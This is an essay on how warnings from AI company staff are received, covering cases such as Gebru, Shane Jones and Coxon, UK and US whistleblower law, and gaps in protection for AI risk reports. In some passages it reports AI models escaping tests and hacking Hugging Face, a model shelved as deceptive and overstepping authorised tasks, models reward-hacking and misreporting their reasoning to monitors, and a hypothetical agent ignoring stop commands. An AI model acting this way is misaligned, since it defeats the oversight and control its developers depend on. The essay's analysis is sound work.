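The second email went to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, and Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She said Google was silencing marginalised people, called an award it had given her "pure gaslighting", and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on the company.

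The next day, Dean wrote that Google couldn't meet Gebru's demands and respected her decision to leave. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), he added that parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google says Gebru resigned, but she says it fired her. Her conditions explain why Google expected her to leave, but not why it ended her employment immediately when she had offered to agree on a date. The email therefore probably affected at least the timing.

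It is still unclear what Google disliked about that email. A manager could break the company's expectations by writing angrily, by telling people to give up on diversity work, or by giving that advice to non-managers. Of these, Dean mentioned only the advice to give up when he wrote to all the research staff, and he asked them to keep going.

Google ordered the paper withdrawn before the angry email was sent, so the email's tone can't explain why Google rejected the paper. Gebru says she had first answered the criticisms in a detailed document that her superiors ignored. Her case therefore fits the possibility, raised by the survey evidence on futility, that some warnings are harsh because earlier ones went unanswered.

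Two of Google's later changes also match complaints in the email. Gebru had written that executives had no incentive to hire more women and that nobody would explain how the company had reviewed her paper. In February 2021, Google tied executives' evaluations partly to diversity goals and promised clearer rules for approving research, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Dean told staff that Google "should have handled the situation with more sensitivity". Former colleagues had protested in the meantime, so the outcry may have influenced Google more than the email did. Dean did not say whether Google's ethics researchers would be free to criticise the technologies it sells, the issue that had started the dispute.

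### Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, tested AI image generators in his spare time. On 1 December 2023, he told his managers that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its own product, Copilot Designer. They sent him to the company's security reporting system. Microsoft closed the case the same day because the flaw didn't seem to affect its network or accounts, according to a reply that Jones shared with GeekWire. Microsoft suggested in the reply that he contact OpenAI, which he did on 9 December.

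After hearing nothing, he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn on 14 December, urging it to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter taken down immediately and would explain later. He deleted it, but says Microsoft never explained why, despite his repeated requests.

*Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024) collects Jones's letters and an internal post, so outsiders can judge his wording. In the post, dated 14 February 2024, he asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily. He described specific faults, such as the prompt "car accident" producing an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car, and also wrote that he respected the product team's work. The post received more than 70,000 views, but Microsoft left the product up.

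On 6 March, he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, repeating many of the same examples. CNBC reported on the letters. By 8 March, Copilot Designer was refusing "pro choice" and other prompts that had produced disturbing pictures, and would no longer show teenagers as assassins with assault rifles. It could still produce violent car crash scenes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

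This case is one of the better comparisons of internal and external channels at an AI developer, because Jones made much the same points in a similar tone in February and March. His internal post had no visible result in three weeks, but Microsoft made specific changes two days after his letters to outsiders, which were covered in the press. The prompts it blocked matched those in the coverage, which makes coincidence unlikely. Microsoft did not credit him. Its spokesperson told CNBC, as quoted by Neowin, that the company was continuously monitoring its filters and "putting additional controls in place". Microsoft had also tightened safeguards after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread in January, so Jones was adding to existing pressure.

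Microsoft and OpenAI said they had investigated Jones's December report and found that his technique did not bypass their safety filters. That could be true without answering his later complaint, which involved innocent requests such as "car accident" that need no trick. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, also reports Jones as saying that ChatGPT, which used the same OpenAI model, already had safeguards against many of these faults, so Microsoft had an obvious remedy to copy.

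There is also little sign that his manner was the obstacle. The security desk's written reason was that the report belonged to somebody else. Jones says a senior leader on Copilot Designer told him that the Office of Responsible AI, where he had sent several reports, did not forward them to the product team, which could have fixed the fault.

Jones kept his job. AIWI's case study *Shane Jones* reports that OpenAI later met him and publicly thanked him for finding another flaw. Although he confronted two companies in public, he used internal channels first and deleted his post when told to, which may have helped him. Microsoft never withdrew the product, and there is no public sign that the board committee opened the investigations he asked for.

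### A lawsuit over robot safety

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, quotes his claim that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

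Gruendel also says in the suit that Figure AI showed investors a safety plan that helped persuade them to invest, then "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed. He warned that this could look like fraud. The round valued the company at $39 billion, so such a warning could have embarrassed executives even if no robot hurt anyone.

He alleges in his complaint that Figure AI treated his concerns as "obstacles, not obligations" and gave a vague "change in business direction" as the reason for dismissing him, according to a report carried by Newsio. A company spokesperson told CNBC that Figure AI dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false, according to KMJournal.

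The change in the stated reason for Gruendel's dismissal is weak evidence of a pretext. The first reason is known only from his complaint, and an employer may tell someone that the business has changed direction to avoid saying that their work was bad. The timing is also weak evidence, as in Beiermeister's case, because raising concerns was Gruendel's job. If he raised one every two weeks, a dismissal on a random day would have a 50% chance of falling within a week of the latest concern.

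No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026. News reports quote little of what Gruendel wrote to executives, so it is still unclear whether his tone mattered. If the case goes to trial, his original messages and performance reviews could become evidence, which would make the case more informative than most such disputes.

### Coxon and the executives who agreed with him

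Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity before the decade ended. In the passages quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had grasped them but felt compelled to race in case someone less careful won, and he called this a "hubristic gamble".

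Coxon's criticism was severe but more careful than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not make such decisions alone. His proposals included agreements between American companies to slow down and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable.

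Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. According to The Irish Times, an employee wrote internally that Coxon "took the group chat public" and called it a good thing. The warning was therefore already familiar to people at the company, and the main change was that Coxon made it publicly.

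Executives responded within days. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing for slowing improvements in AI capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) argues that this showed Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts, since Amodei accepted the warning and still planned to keep building.

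Coxon's resignation was not the only event that could have influenced the four AI executives who responded to it. Anthropic and OpenAI had each called for a global slowdown in June. In July, about a week apart, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic announced a similar escape. The Associated Press reported that both companies paused some evaluations. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that development was too fast. Coxon said the Hugging Face hack had added to his concerns, so it contributed both to his resignation and to the circumstances in which the executives responded.

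His posts probably had most influence on the timing. They reached over 100 million people overnight, and AI workers then urged their executives to pause. An executive who already favoured a slowdown had strong reason to say so that week. Drafts of Amodei's essay from before 8 September, if there are any, would show whether he had planned to say much the same anyway.

Several people had left AI companies publicly in February without drawing a comparable reaction. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a letter from Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned that "the world is in peril", and a newspaper article in which Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. Sharma wrote about crises well beyond AI, and Hitzig wrote about a product decision. Coxon's claim was clearer and more frightening, which may explain some of the difference, though the events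 of July may explain more.

An invented example shows how the same act can have such different effects. Suppose ten employees privately want a slowdown, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody else to speak, and the second needs two others. The first speaks, but nobody follows. Now suppose an alarming incident makes people bolder, so the second needs only one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person's statement then leads all ten to speak. Only the first would have spoken without the incident, and nobody would have if the first had stayed silent, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the result the incident or the first statement caused.

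In October, while resignations and public testimony continued, thezvi's *AI #189* called this kind of chain reaction a preference cascade. The Irish Times describes an attempt to make the effect last. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and asked those who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage.

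The resignation changed what executives said in public, but its effect on the speed of development is unclear. Altman's offer depended on his rivals also slowing down, and Anthropic released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's essay.

### A test result that stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

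A failed test has advantages over an engineer's warning because it contains no insult and nobody has to decide whether it comes from a hothead. The company also had a standard to compare the result with, so the developers had to show that the model was good enough. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to show instead that launching was unsafe.

But people choose what to test and where to set the standard. An employee who thinks the tests overlook a danger still has to persuade someone. The two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face hack failed to do so.

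The timing also makes it hard to compare this decision with earlier ones. OpenAI shelved the model two months after the hack and about three weeks after Coxon resigned, when releasing a deceptive model would have been unusually embarrassing. Public warnings may therefore have made executives take the test result more seriously. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

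One shelved model also does not show how often failed tests stop a release. If a model narrowly fails and the company changes the standard and releases it anyway, outsiders may never find out. To judge whether test results work better than personal warnings, they would need a list of every failed test and what the company did next.

### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

By November, some staff doubted that holding back a single release would be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

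Her sources gave technical reasons. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tasks, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. The models also write down less of their reasoning, and the most advanced ones sometimes give a false account of it to satisfy a monitor. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some staff believed researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

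In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the main claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might choose to go more slowly at a cost to its own interests. The spokesperson cited as evidence that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

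Anthropic's answer arguably supports the staff who wanted to go further. Some of them had suggested keeping the most powerful models inside the company, and the spokesperson gave a reason to think this would not be enough. But a company that says it "may" slow down hasn't specified what test result or incident would make it do so, and neither reply committed the company to a particular delay.

Because these employees were anonymous, the companies could not dismiss them for their tone, or make the argument about their personalities, without first finding out who they were. But readers could not check how much each source knew. Two dozen people is a small share of the staff, since Anthropic alone had more than 5,000, so the article is good evidence that serious concern existed but weaker evidence of how common it was.

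### The case for objecting loudly

Wiblin's essay argues that employees should object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes resign in public, because government may be too slow to act. He thinks such protests have so far achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will leave and recruits will stay away.

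His main example from Anthropic is a draft federal law that the company promoted privately until it leaked in October 2026. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to stop the training of a dangerous model. The government would have to prove to one court in Washington that a risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans and independent evaluations. Critics attacked the proposal online, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on states' powers.

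thezvi, in *AI #191*, also thought that Amodei's response improved on Anthropic's first explanations, which had made matters worse. So criticism had some effect within weeks. But when Wiblin wrote, Anthropic seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, and unwilling to let them halt a model. It had given way on lesser points and kept the provision he considered most important.

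The example also doesn't show that Anthropic feared losing staff. The company may have been worried about Congress, or about investors in the weeks before it sold shares to the public. There is better evidence that Google feared losing staff. After the protests over Gebru's departure, it told employees that it would double the number of human resources staff working on retention.

A rough calculation shows how much a company might concede for fear of losing engineers. Suppose 200 engineers object to a decision, and each is 5 percentage points more likely to leave if the company refuses to reconsider. By refusing, the company should expect to lose ten more of them than it otherwise would. If replacing each one costs $5 million, the company gains from any concession that prevents those departures and costs less than $50 million. Blocking a few prompts or redrafting a clause would cost far less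 than that, but delaying a flagship model may cost more.

The cases fit this pattern fairly well. Microsoft blocked prompts but kept its image generator running. Google changed its procedures but did not settle whether its researchers could criticise its products. Executives who called for a slowdown made it conditional on what their rivals did. The one clearly expensive decision, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, came after the model failed a test, though loud objections may have helped set the standard it failed to meet. Fear of losing staff also has a limited effect, since it did not stop OpenAI from dismissing three well-known researchers in October.

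Wiblin's track record may also look better than it is, because people remember criticism that worked. The record should also include the February resignations and any employee who complained loudly in a meeting and achieved nothing.

### What confrontation can cost

Someone who confronts a company in public may lose access to it. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so he will not be there to find faults in Anthropic's next model. Gebru could no longer review Google's products from inside. A safety researcher who stays and keeps executives' trust may influence dozens of small decisions that go unreported.

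Public disclosure can also hurt colleagues. Executives who expect their messages to leak may discuss plans with fewer people, so fewer employees are able to notice a danger. Public argument can also shift to the people involved. thezvi wrote in October that opponents were mainly answering the new warnings with personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety, particularly effective altruism, a movement whose members have long been prominent in the field. People who believe those attacks may reject the next warning because of who gave it.

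These consequences are serious, but the cases suggest that they vary widely. Jones went to the press and to regulators, but OpenAI still met him and later accepted his help. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for controlling superintelligent AI, but in November Mills still referred to him as Anthropic's alignment lead. The companies may have found it easier to keep working with them because Jones had given specific, checkable examples and Hubinger had credited Anthropic with trying its best.

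Access is also worth less to someone whose warnings are ignored. Suppose a researcher who stays silent in public can influence 20 decisions a year and has a 1% chance of improving each one, while a public resignation has a 10% chance of improving one equally important decision. Staying is the better choice, because it should improve 0.2 decisions in the first year, compared with 0.1 for resigning. If executives stop listening and the chance falls to 0.1%, staying should improve only 0.02 a year. It would then take five years to match the resignation, which may be too long if the dangerous decision is about next month's release.

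One person's loss of access can also give colleagues more influence. After Coxon left, colleagues who kept their jobs found it easier to press executives for a pause. A company that loses one critic can end up with many more inside, which is better for safety than the loss of one researcher suggests. But enough of them have to stay. If every worried employee followed Coxon out, the people left to run the tests would be those who saw the least reason to stop a release.

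## Court decisions on whether a warner can be punished for manner

Employers who dismiss someone soon after a warning often say that they objected to the person's behaviour, not the warning. This defence relies on what British lawyers call separability, the idea that an employer may punish someone for the manner of a disclosure without punishing them for the disclosure itself. American judges apply different tests to the same problem. Politeness does not reliably predict who wins. A London auditor whom a tribunal found careful and conciliatory lost her whistleblowing claim, while an abrasive employee of an American power company, who often accused colleagues of lying, won before the first judge to hear the case.

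### Kong v Gulf International Bank

Kong was head of financial audit at the British subsidiary of a Bahraini bank. In a draft audit report, she raised concerns that a legal agreement for one of the bank's products gave too little protection when the other party was not a bank, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's hearing summary, *Kong (appellant) v Gulf International Bank (UK) Ltd (respondent)* (2022). On 22 October 2018, she told the bank's head of legal, Jenny Harding, that the template agreement was unsuitable. Harding disagreed, and Kong questioned Harding's awareness of the legal issue. Harding then complained to the chief executive and the head of human resources that Kong had criticised her professional integrity, according to Doyle Clayton's *Whistleblowing claims*.

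Those two and Kong's line manager decided to dismiss her, and she lost her job without notice on 3 December. The dismissal letter called her approach entirely unacceptable and said her "behaviour, manner and approach" had left colleagues not wanting to work with her, according to L&E Global (2021), an alliance of employment law firms. BDBF's *Whistleblowers beware* notes that her concerns nonetheless stayed in the final audit report.

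In *Ms L Kong v Gulf International Bank (UK) Limited*, the bank accepted that Kong had made protected disclosures and that it had not followed a fair procedure. The Employment Tribunal upheld her claim for ordinary unfair dismissal, which depends on whether the employer acted reasonably. It found that she had done nothing to contribute to her dismissal. It also refused to reduce her compensation to reflect the possibility that a fair procedure would also have led to her dismissal.

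A dismissal is automatically unfair if the only or principal reason for it is a protected disclosure. Kong lost this claim because the tribunal concluded that the three people who dismissed her did so because of her explicit criticism of Harding's competence. Losing it may have cost her a large sum, since British law at the time capped compensation for ordinary unfair dismissal but not for dismissal over a protected disclosure, and she had valued her case at up to £2.6 million.

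The judge who heard Kong's first appeal explained that she had disclosed that the agreement lacked safeguards and put the bank at risk of breaking regulatory requirements. The judge said it was, in principle, a separate question who had caused the problem and whether they deserved criticism for it.

The Court of Appeal agreed in July 2022. Littleton Chambers' *Kong in the Court of Appeal* quotes Lady Justice Simler explaining that separability is a label for one step in finding the employer's real reason, and "not a rule of law". A tribunal first decides as a matter of fact why the employer acted. It then asks whether that reason is separate from the disclosure, or so closely connected to it that "a distinction cannot fairly and sensibly be drawn".

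The court also said that an employer can't usually treat upset or inherent criticism as separate misconduct, because both are normally part of a disclosure. An auditor who says that a contract is unsafe implies that the lawyer responsible for it has missed something, and the bank couldn't have relied on that implication alone. On the tribunal's findings, Kong had gone further by telling Harding so. The court expected few employers to succeed with this kind of distinction. In January 2023, the UK Supreme Court refused Kong permission for a further appeal in *Kong v Gulf International Bank (UK) Ltd* (2023) because she had raised no arguable point of law.

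### The objection to the Kong decision

In *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022), Protect, a British whistleblowing charity that had intervened in the appeal, objects that an employer can now dismiss someone who raised concerns reasonably, so long as the employer sincerely found the behaviour objectionable. Protect points out that the tribunal had called Kong's disclosure "conciliatory in tone and careful". She had therefore followed the usual advice on wording, but she still lost protection.

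Littleton Chambers, whose members include the bank's counsel, replies that the disclosure either was the reason for the dismissal or wasn't. On this view, tribunals already ask the right question and only need to watch for employers who invent a complaint about conduct.

The courts have a good reason to allow some separation between a warning and the manner in which it is given. Otherwise, an employee could attach any amount of abuse to a safety report. In a 1976 case about trade union activities, a judge warned that legal protection must not become "a cloak or an excuse" for conduct that would ordinarily justify dismissal. That concern does not apply well to Kong's case, because the tribunal found that her conduct did not justify dismissing her.

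Protect's objection is also strong because implied and explicit criticism are hard to separate in a real argument. Once Harding had rejected the audit finding, Kong could hardly defend it without suggesting that Harding had misunderstood the law. The tribunal also found that the disclosure itself had materially influenced how Harding treated Kong, although Kong had brought that part of her claim too late. It did not accept Kong's argument that Harding's motives should be attributed to the bank. Someone who resents a warning can therefore complain about the warner's behaviour and give colleagues a reason for dismissal that the law treats as separate from the warning.

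In 2019, a senior underwriter, Argence-Lafon, told his managers that an insurance claim over an oil well, potentially worth $53.6 million, was probably invalid. Two firms of loss adjusters disagreed with him, and his manager eventually told him it was time to move on. He replied that he was still convinced. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *O Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* (2025), his first three warnings were protected disclosures because he had reasonable grounds for them, but the original tribunal did not accept that his two warnings after the second review were protected. He lost his claim of automatic unfair dismissal, but the appeal judges found that the tribunal had judged the ordinary fairness of his dismissal without properly considering the company's internal appeal.

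### How much heat American law allows

Nuclear workers have brought many of the American cases about angry warnings, because the Energy Reorganization Act forbids employers from punishing them for reporting safety concerns. The US Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* summarises rulings by the department's judges, by the Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals from their decisions, and by federal courts.

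These rulings allow employees to be somewhat heated when they raise concerns. In Williams v. Mason & Hanger (2002), employees had questioned how their colleagues took weapons apart, and the first judge blamed the hostility they faced partly on their own provocative conduct, such as threatening lawsuits and shutdowns. The board said this was the wrong standard. Employees lose protection only if their misconduct is "indefensible" in the circumstances, and bypassing the chain of command is not enough by itself.

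In Smalls (2001), an employee of South Carolina Electric & Gas had often accused others of lying. The judge noted that Smalls had not sworn, trespassed or made threats. The accusations were also part of the warning, since Smalls believed that colleagues were covering something up. The company therefore couldn't show that it would have given Smalls the same poor performance rating without the whistleblowing. Kong's criticism of Harding was much milder, but the British tribunal treated it as separate from her warning.

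People whose job is to find faults may get extra leeway. In Mackowiak (1984), a federal appeals court held that the Labor Department was wrong to fault a quality inspector for the form of his complaints. His conduct arose from his duties, and nobody argued that it made him worse at his job.

There are firm limits, though:

- In Hadley (1992), a worker who had contacted the Environmental Protection Agency let loose a stream of obscenities when called away from photographing alleged hazards. The employer could dismiss him for it.
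- In Couty (1992), an employee abused and threatened supervisors on at least three occasions, and lost.
- In Garn (1995), a former employee painted messages on public roads near the homes of several of the company's staff. The company could keep him off its site.

Swearing seems most likely to justify dismissal when combined with threats or a refusal to obey. One federal court ruled in 1986 that abusive and profane language "coupled with defiant conduct" justifies dismissal. Another decided in 1974 that an employee who called the company's president a "son-of-a-bitch" during a labour dispute had not gone too far.

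An employer also doesn't have to be right about what the employee did. In a 1991 case, a company dismissed a worker because it sincerely believed he had assaulted a colleague. It did not have to prove the assault, because acting on a sincere but mistaken belief is not retaliation under the law.

### Speegle v. Stone & Webster

In early 2004, James Speegle was a painting foreman for the contractor Stone & Webster at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. He worked inside a large vessel that would supply cooling water to the reactor in a meltdown, and chipped paint could clog the pumps. That May, the company announced that it would let apprentices do work the plant's painting manual had reserved for fully trained painters. Speegle objected several times that this was unsafe, while some other painters feared for their jobs. The company consulted engineers, had the manual changed and told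 the painters the matter was closed.

On 22 May, a supervisor presented the new rules at a safety meeting. Speegle told him loudly, in front of the crew, that he and management could take the manual and "shove it up your ass". The company suspended Speegle and two days later decided to dismiss him for insubordination. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Stone & Webster Constr., Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Labor* (2012), the company had dismissed two other employees for abusing supervisors, but only after warning each of them.

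Under the nuclear law, an employee must first prove that the warning was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning it played some part. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee even without the warning. Speegle's case went back and forth over these two points for ten years.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
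| After the dismissal | Labor Department investigators | Dismissed his complaint |
| Before September 2009 | First judge | Against Speegle: no proof that his safety complaints were related to the dismissal |
| September 2009 | Review board | For Speegle: the company's explanations had shifted, and it had treated the other two employees more gently |
| Between 2009 and 2012 | Second judge, then the board | Awarded him lost pay and other damages |
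| June 2012 | Federal appeals court | Granted the company's petition and sent the case back to the board |
| Early 2013 | Review board | For Speegle again: his outburst and his safety complaints were "inextricably intertwined" |
| Later in 2013 | Second judge | For the company: it would have dismissed him anyway |
| April 2014 | Review board, by two to one | The judge's reasoning was incomplete and he must reconsider |
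| July 2014 | Second judge | For the company again |
| December 2014 | Review board | For the company |

The April 2014 decision has mattered most to later whistleblowers. The US Department of Labor's digest quotes the board as saying that an employer must prove what it "would have" done, not just what it could have done. Relevant evidence includes the employee's work record, how the employer treated others who did the same thing, and whether the punishment was proportionate.

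The board also told judges to ask whether the employer would still have dismissed the person if there had been no warning. If safety complaints caused tension before an outburst, the judge must assume that the tension never arose, too.

Speegle still lost under the test that his own case had established, as The Employment Law Group's *ARB Affirms Dismissal of Standard-Setting Case* observes. The judge found that his outburst mentioned only the painters' jobs, not safety. The dispute over jobs would have caused tension even without a safety complaint. A manager had also taken his words as a refusal to follow the new policy, and the company had not dismissed anyone for objecting before the meeting. The board accepted this reasoning, although it admitted in the US Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board December 2014* (2014) that the company's case was not strong.

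On this reasoning, Speegle might have done better if he had been just as rude but had also explained the danger with the pumps, because that remark would have been much harder to separate from his earlier warnings.

### Abuse during group action

Another possible defence is the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law that protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. The board that enforces it used to give these employees leeway for outbursts. When an employee abused a manager, the board considered where it happened, what they were discussing, how bad the outburst was, and whether the employer had provoked it by breaking labour law.

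In General Motors (2020), the board adopted a stricter rule. The employee's side must show that the group activity was a motivating factor in the punishment, and the employer then wins if it proves it would probably have punished the same abuse anyway. The board returned to the lenient approach in Lion Elastomers (2023), but a federal appeals court set that decision aside on procedural grounds in July 2024 and told the board to apply the 2020 rule to the case. It is therefore safer for an employee to assume the stricter rule applies.

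The act excludes supervisors, managers who shape company policy, independent contractors and government employees, among others. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement to direct, discipline or hire other staff, so the head of an AI safety team may well be excluded. The act usually does not protect an employee who complains alone and only on their own behalf. It also may not protect a group whose complaint is purely about danger to the public, since the act is about conditions at work.

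### Why the burden of proof can decide a case

A warner can win under one law and lose under another on the same facts. Suppose a tribunal concludes that a company dismissed an inspector mainly for shouting and partly for the warning the inspector was shouting about. It also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed someone who shouted as loudly about something else. The "clear and convincing" standard means highly probable. The law sets no percentage, but suppose the tribunal requires 75%.

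| Law | Test | Result for the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| British, automatic unfair dismissal | The disclosure must be the principal reason | Loses, because the shouting was |
| British, other harm to a whistleblower | The disclosure must be a material influence | Wins |
| US nuclear | The disclosure must be a contributing factor; the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway | Wins, because 60% is below 75% |
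| US water pollution | The disclosure must be a motivating factor; the employer must then show that it would more likely than not have done the same anyway | Loses, because 60% is above 50% |

Kong could have challenged her dismissal under the easier test in the second row, but only by suing the individuals who had made the decision. She represented herself, and the tribunal explained this to her on the second day of her hearing. She said she had not wanted to make the case personal, then asked to add two of those individuals to the claim, but the tribunal refused.

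She might also have done better under the American nuclear rule. Without her disclosure, she and Harding would not have had the argument in which she questioned Harding's legal awareness. Under the 2014 Speegle decision, a judge would have to disregard that argument when deciding whether the bank would have dismissed her anyway. The bank would have had to prove that it would have dismissed her for the other incidents it claimed to have found.

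Employers sometimes meet the higher burden. In Chen v. Dana-Farber (2011), a research fellow proved that reporting a radiation spill had contributed to her dismissal, but she lost because her relationship with her supervisor had broken down before the spill. In a 2015 case, Duke Energy and its contractor won partly because two workers who were involved in the same incident but had given no warning also lost their jobs.

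### A researcher who says "reckless" and "dishonest"

Suppose a researcher at the company with the faulty agent has seen the logs of the four times the agent failed to stop. A colleague, Daniel Price, wrote in a summary that the agent always stopped. At an all-staff meeting, the researcher announces, "Releasing this on Thursday is reckless, and Daniel Price was dishonest about the tests." The company dismisses the researcher for humiliating Price. Assume that the relevant law covers this kind of danger, which is far from certain.

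A British tribunal would first ask whether the researcher had disclosed any information. "Reckless" is only an opinion, so the researcher would also need to have reported the four failures, at the meeting or earlier. If the researcher had done so, the word is probably inherent criticism, because it is hard to say that a release endangers people without implying that someone is taking an unjustified risk.

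Calling Price "dishonest" is riskier for the researcher. If the warning is about the stop command, Price's honesty is a separate matter, as Harding's competence was, and the researcher would probably lose the automatic unfair dismissal claim. If the warning is that Price falsified a safety report, the company would find it much harder to separate the accusation from the warning, but the researcher would need reasonable grounds to believe that Price knew about the failures. In either case, the researcher could still win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim if the company had acted unreasonably, for example by holding no hearing.

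The researcher's position looks better under a law like the US nuclear whistleblower law. The company punished a statement about test results, so the warning almost certainly contributed to the dismissal. Smalls is the closest precedent, though it is only one judge's decision. The researcher did not swear, threaten anyone or refuse an instruction, and the outburst was about safety, unlike Speegle's.

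The company could still try to prove that it would have dismissed anyone who called a colleague dishonest in front of the whole staff. The best evidence would be how it treated the last person who insulted a colleague at a meeting about a minor matter, such as office parking. If that person was only given a disciplinary warning, the company's defence would be weak.

The researcher would also risk punishment if the accusation had no basis. In 2003, the board upheld the dismissal of a Baltimore teacher who had sent parents a letter wrongly claiming that a school's water contained lead, and had circulated similar unfounded claims about other schools. Labour law would probably not protect the researcher, because the researcher spoke alone and about a danger to the public.

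The researcher could have lowered the legal risk without softening the warning by saying, "The agent ignored the stop command in 4 of 50 runs. The summary says it always stopped. Releasing it on Thursday would be reckless." Listeners can tell from this that the summary is wrong, and it contains no insult to Price that the company could punish. If the researcher has evidence that Price lied, they can report that separately to the compliance team.

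## Laws that protect people who report AI risks

Kong and Speegle could go to court because the law protected the kind of warning they gave. A researcher at an AI company may not have that protection. Whistleblower laws that cover private employers mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and a company can often train or release a dangerous AI model without breaking any law.

### Dangers that break no law

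*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example of what whistleblower laws can miss. A company's tests show that users can trick a new model into planning cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits after a disaster, but an employee who told a government agency in confidence beforehand might have no remedy if the company fired them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

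*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, treats section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI developers, because most of these companies have their headquarters in the state. The section protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a breach of any federal, state or local law. They can report to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The section doesn't cover independent contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, or reports of dangers that break no law.

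Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who shows a regulator the design of a lawful but dangerous model can't rely on that immunity, even if the design is the evidence of the danger. LawAI accepts that some limits are necessary, because a law that protected every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees.

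A hypothetical case helps to compare the laws. A researcher on a company's safety team concludes that the next training run could produce a model that escapes the company's control and kills thousands of people. The run breaks no law and is consistent with the company's published safety plan. The researcher sends an analysis to the board, which lets the run go ahead. The researcher then sends the analysis to METR, which is evaluating the company's models under contract, and the company fires the researcher. Section 1102.5 protects neither report, because neither discloses a violation.

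### California's SB 53

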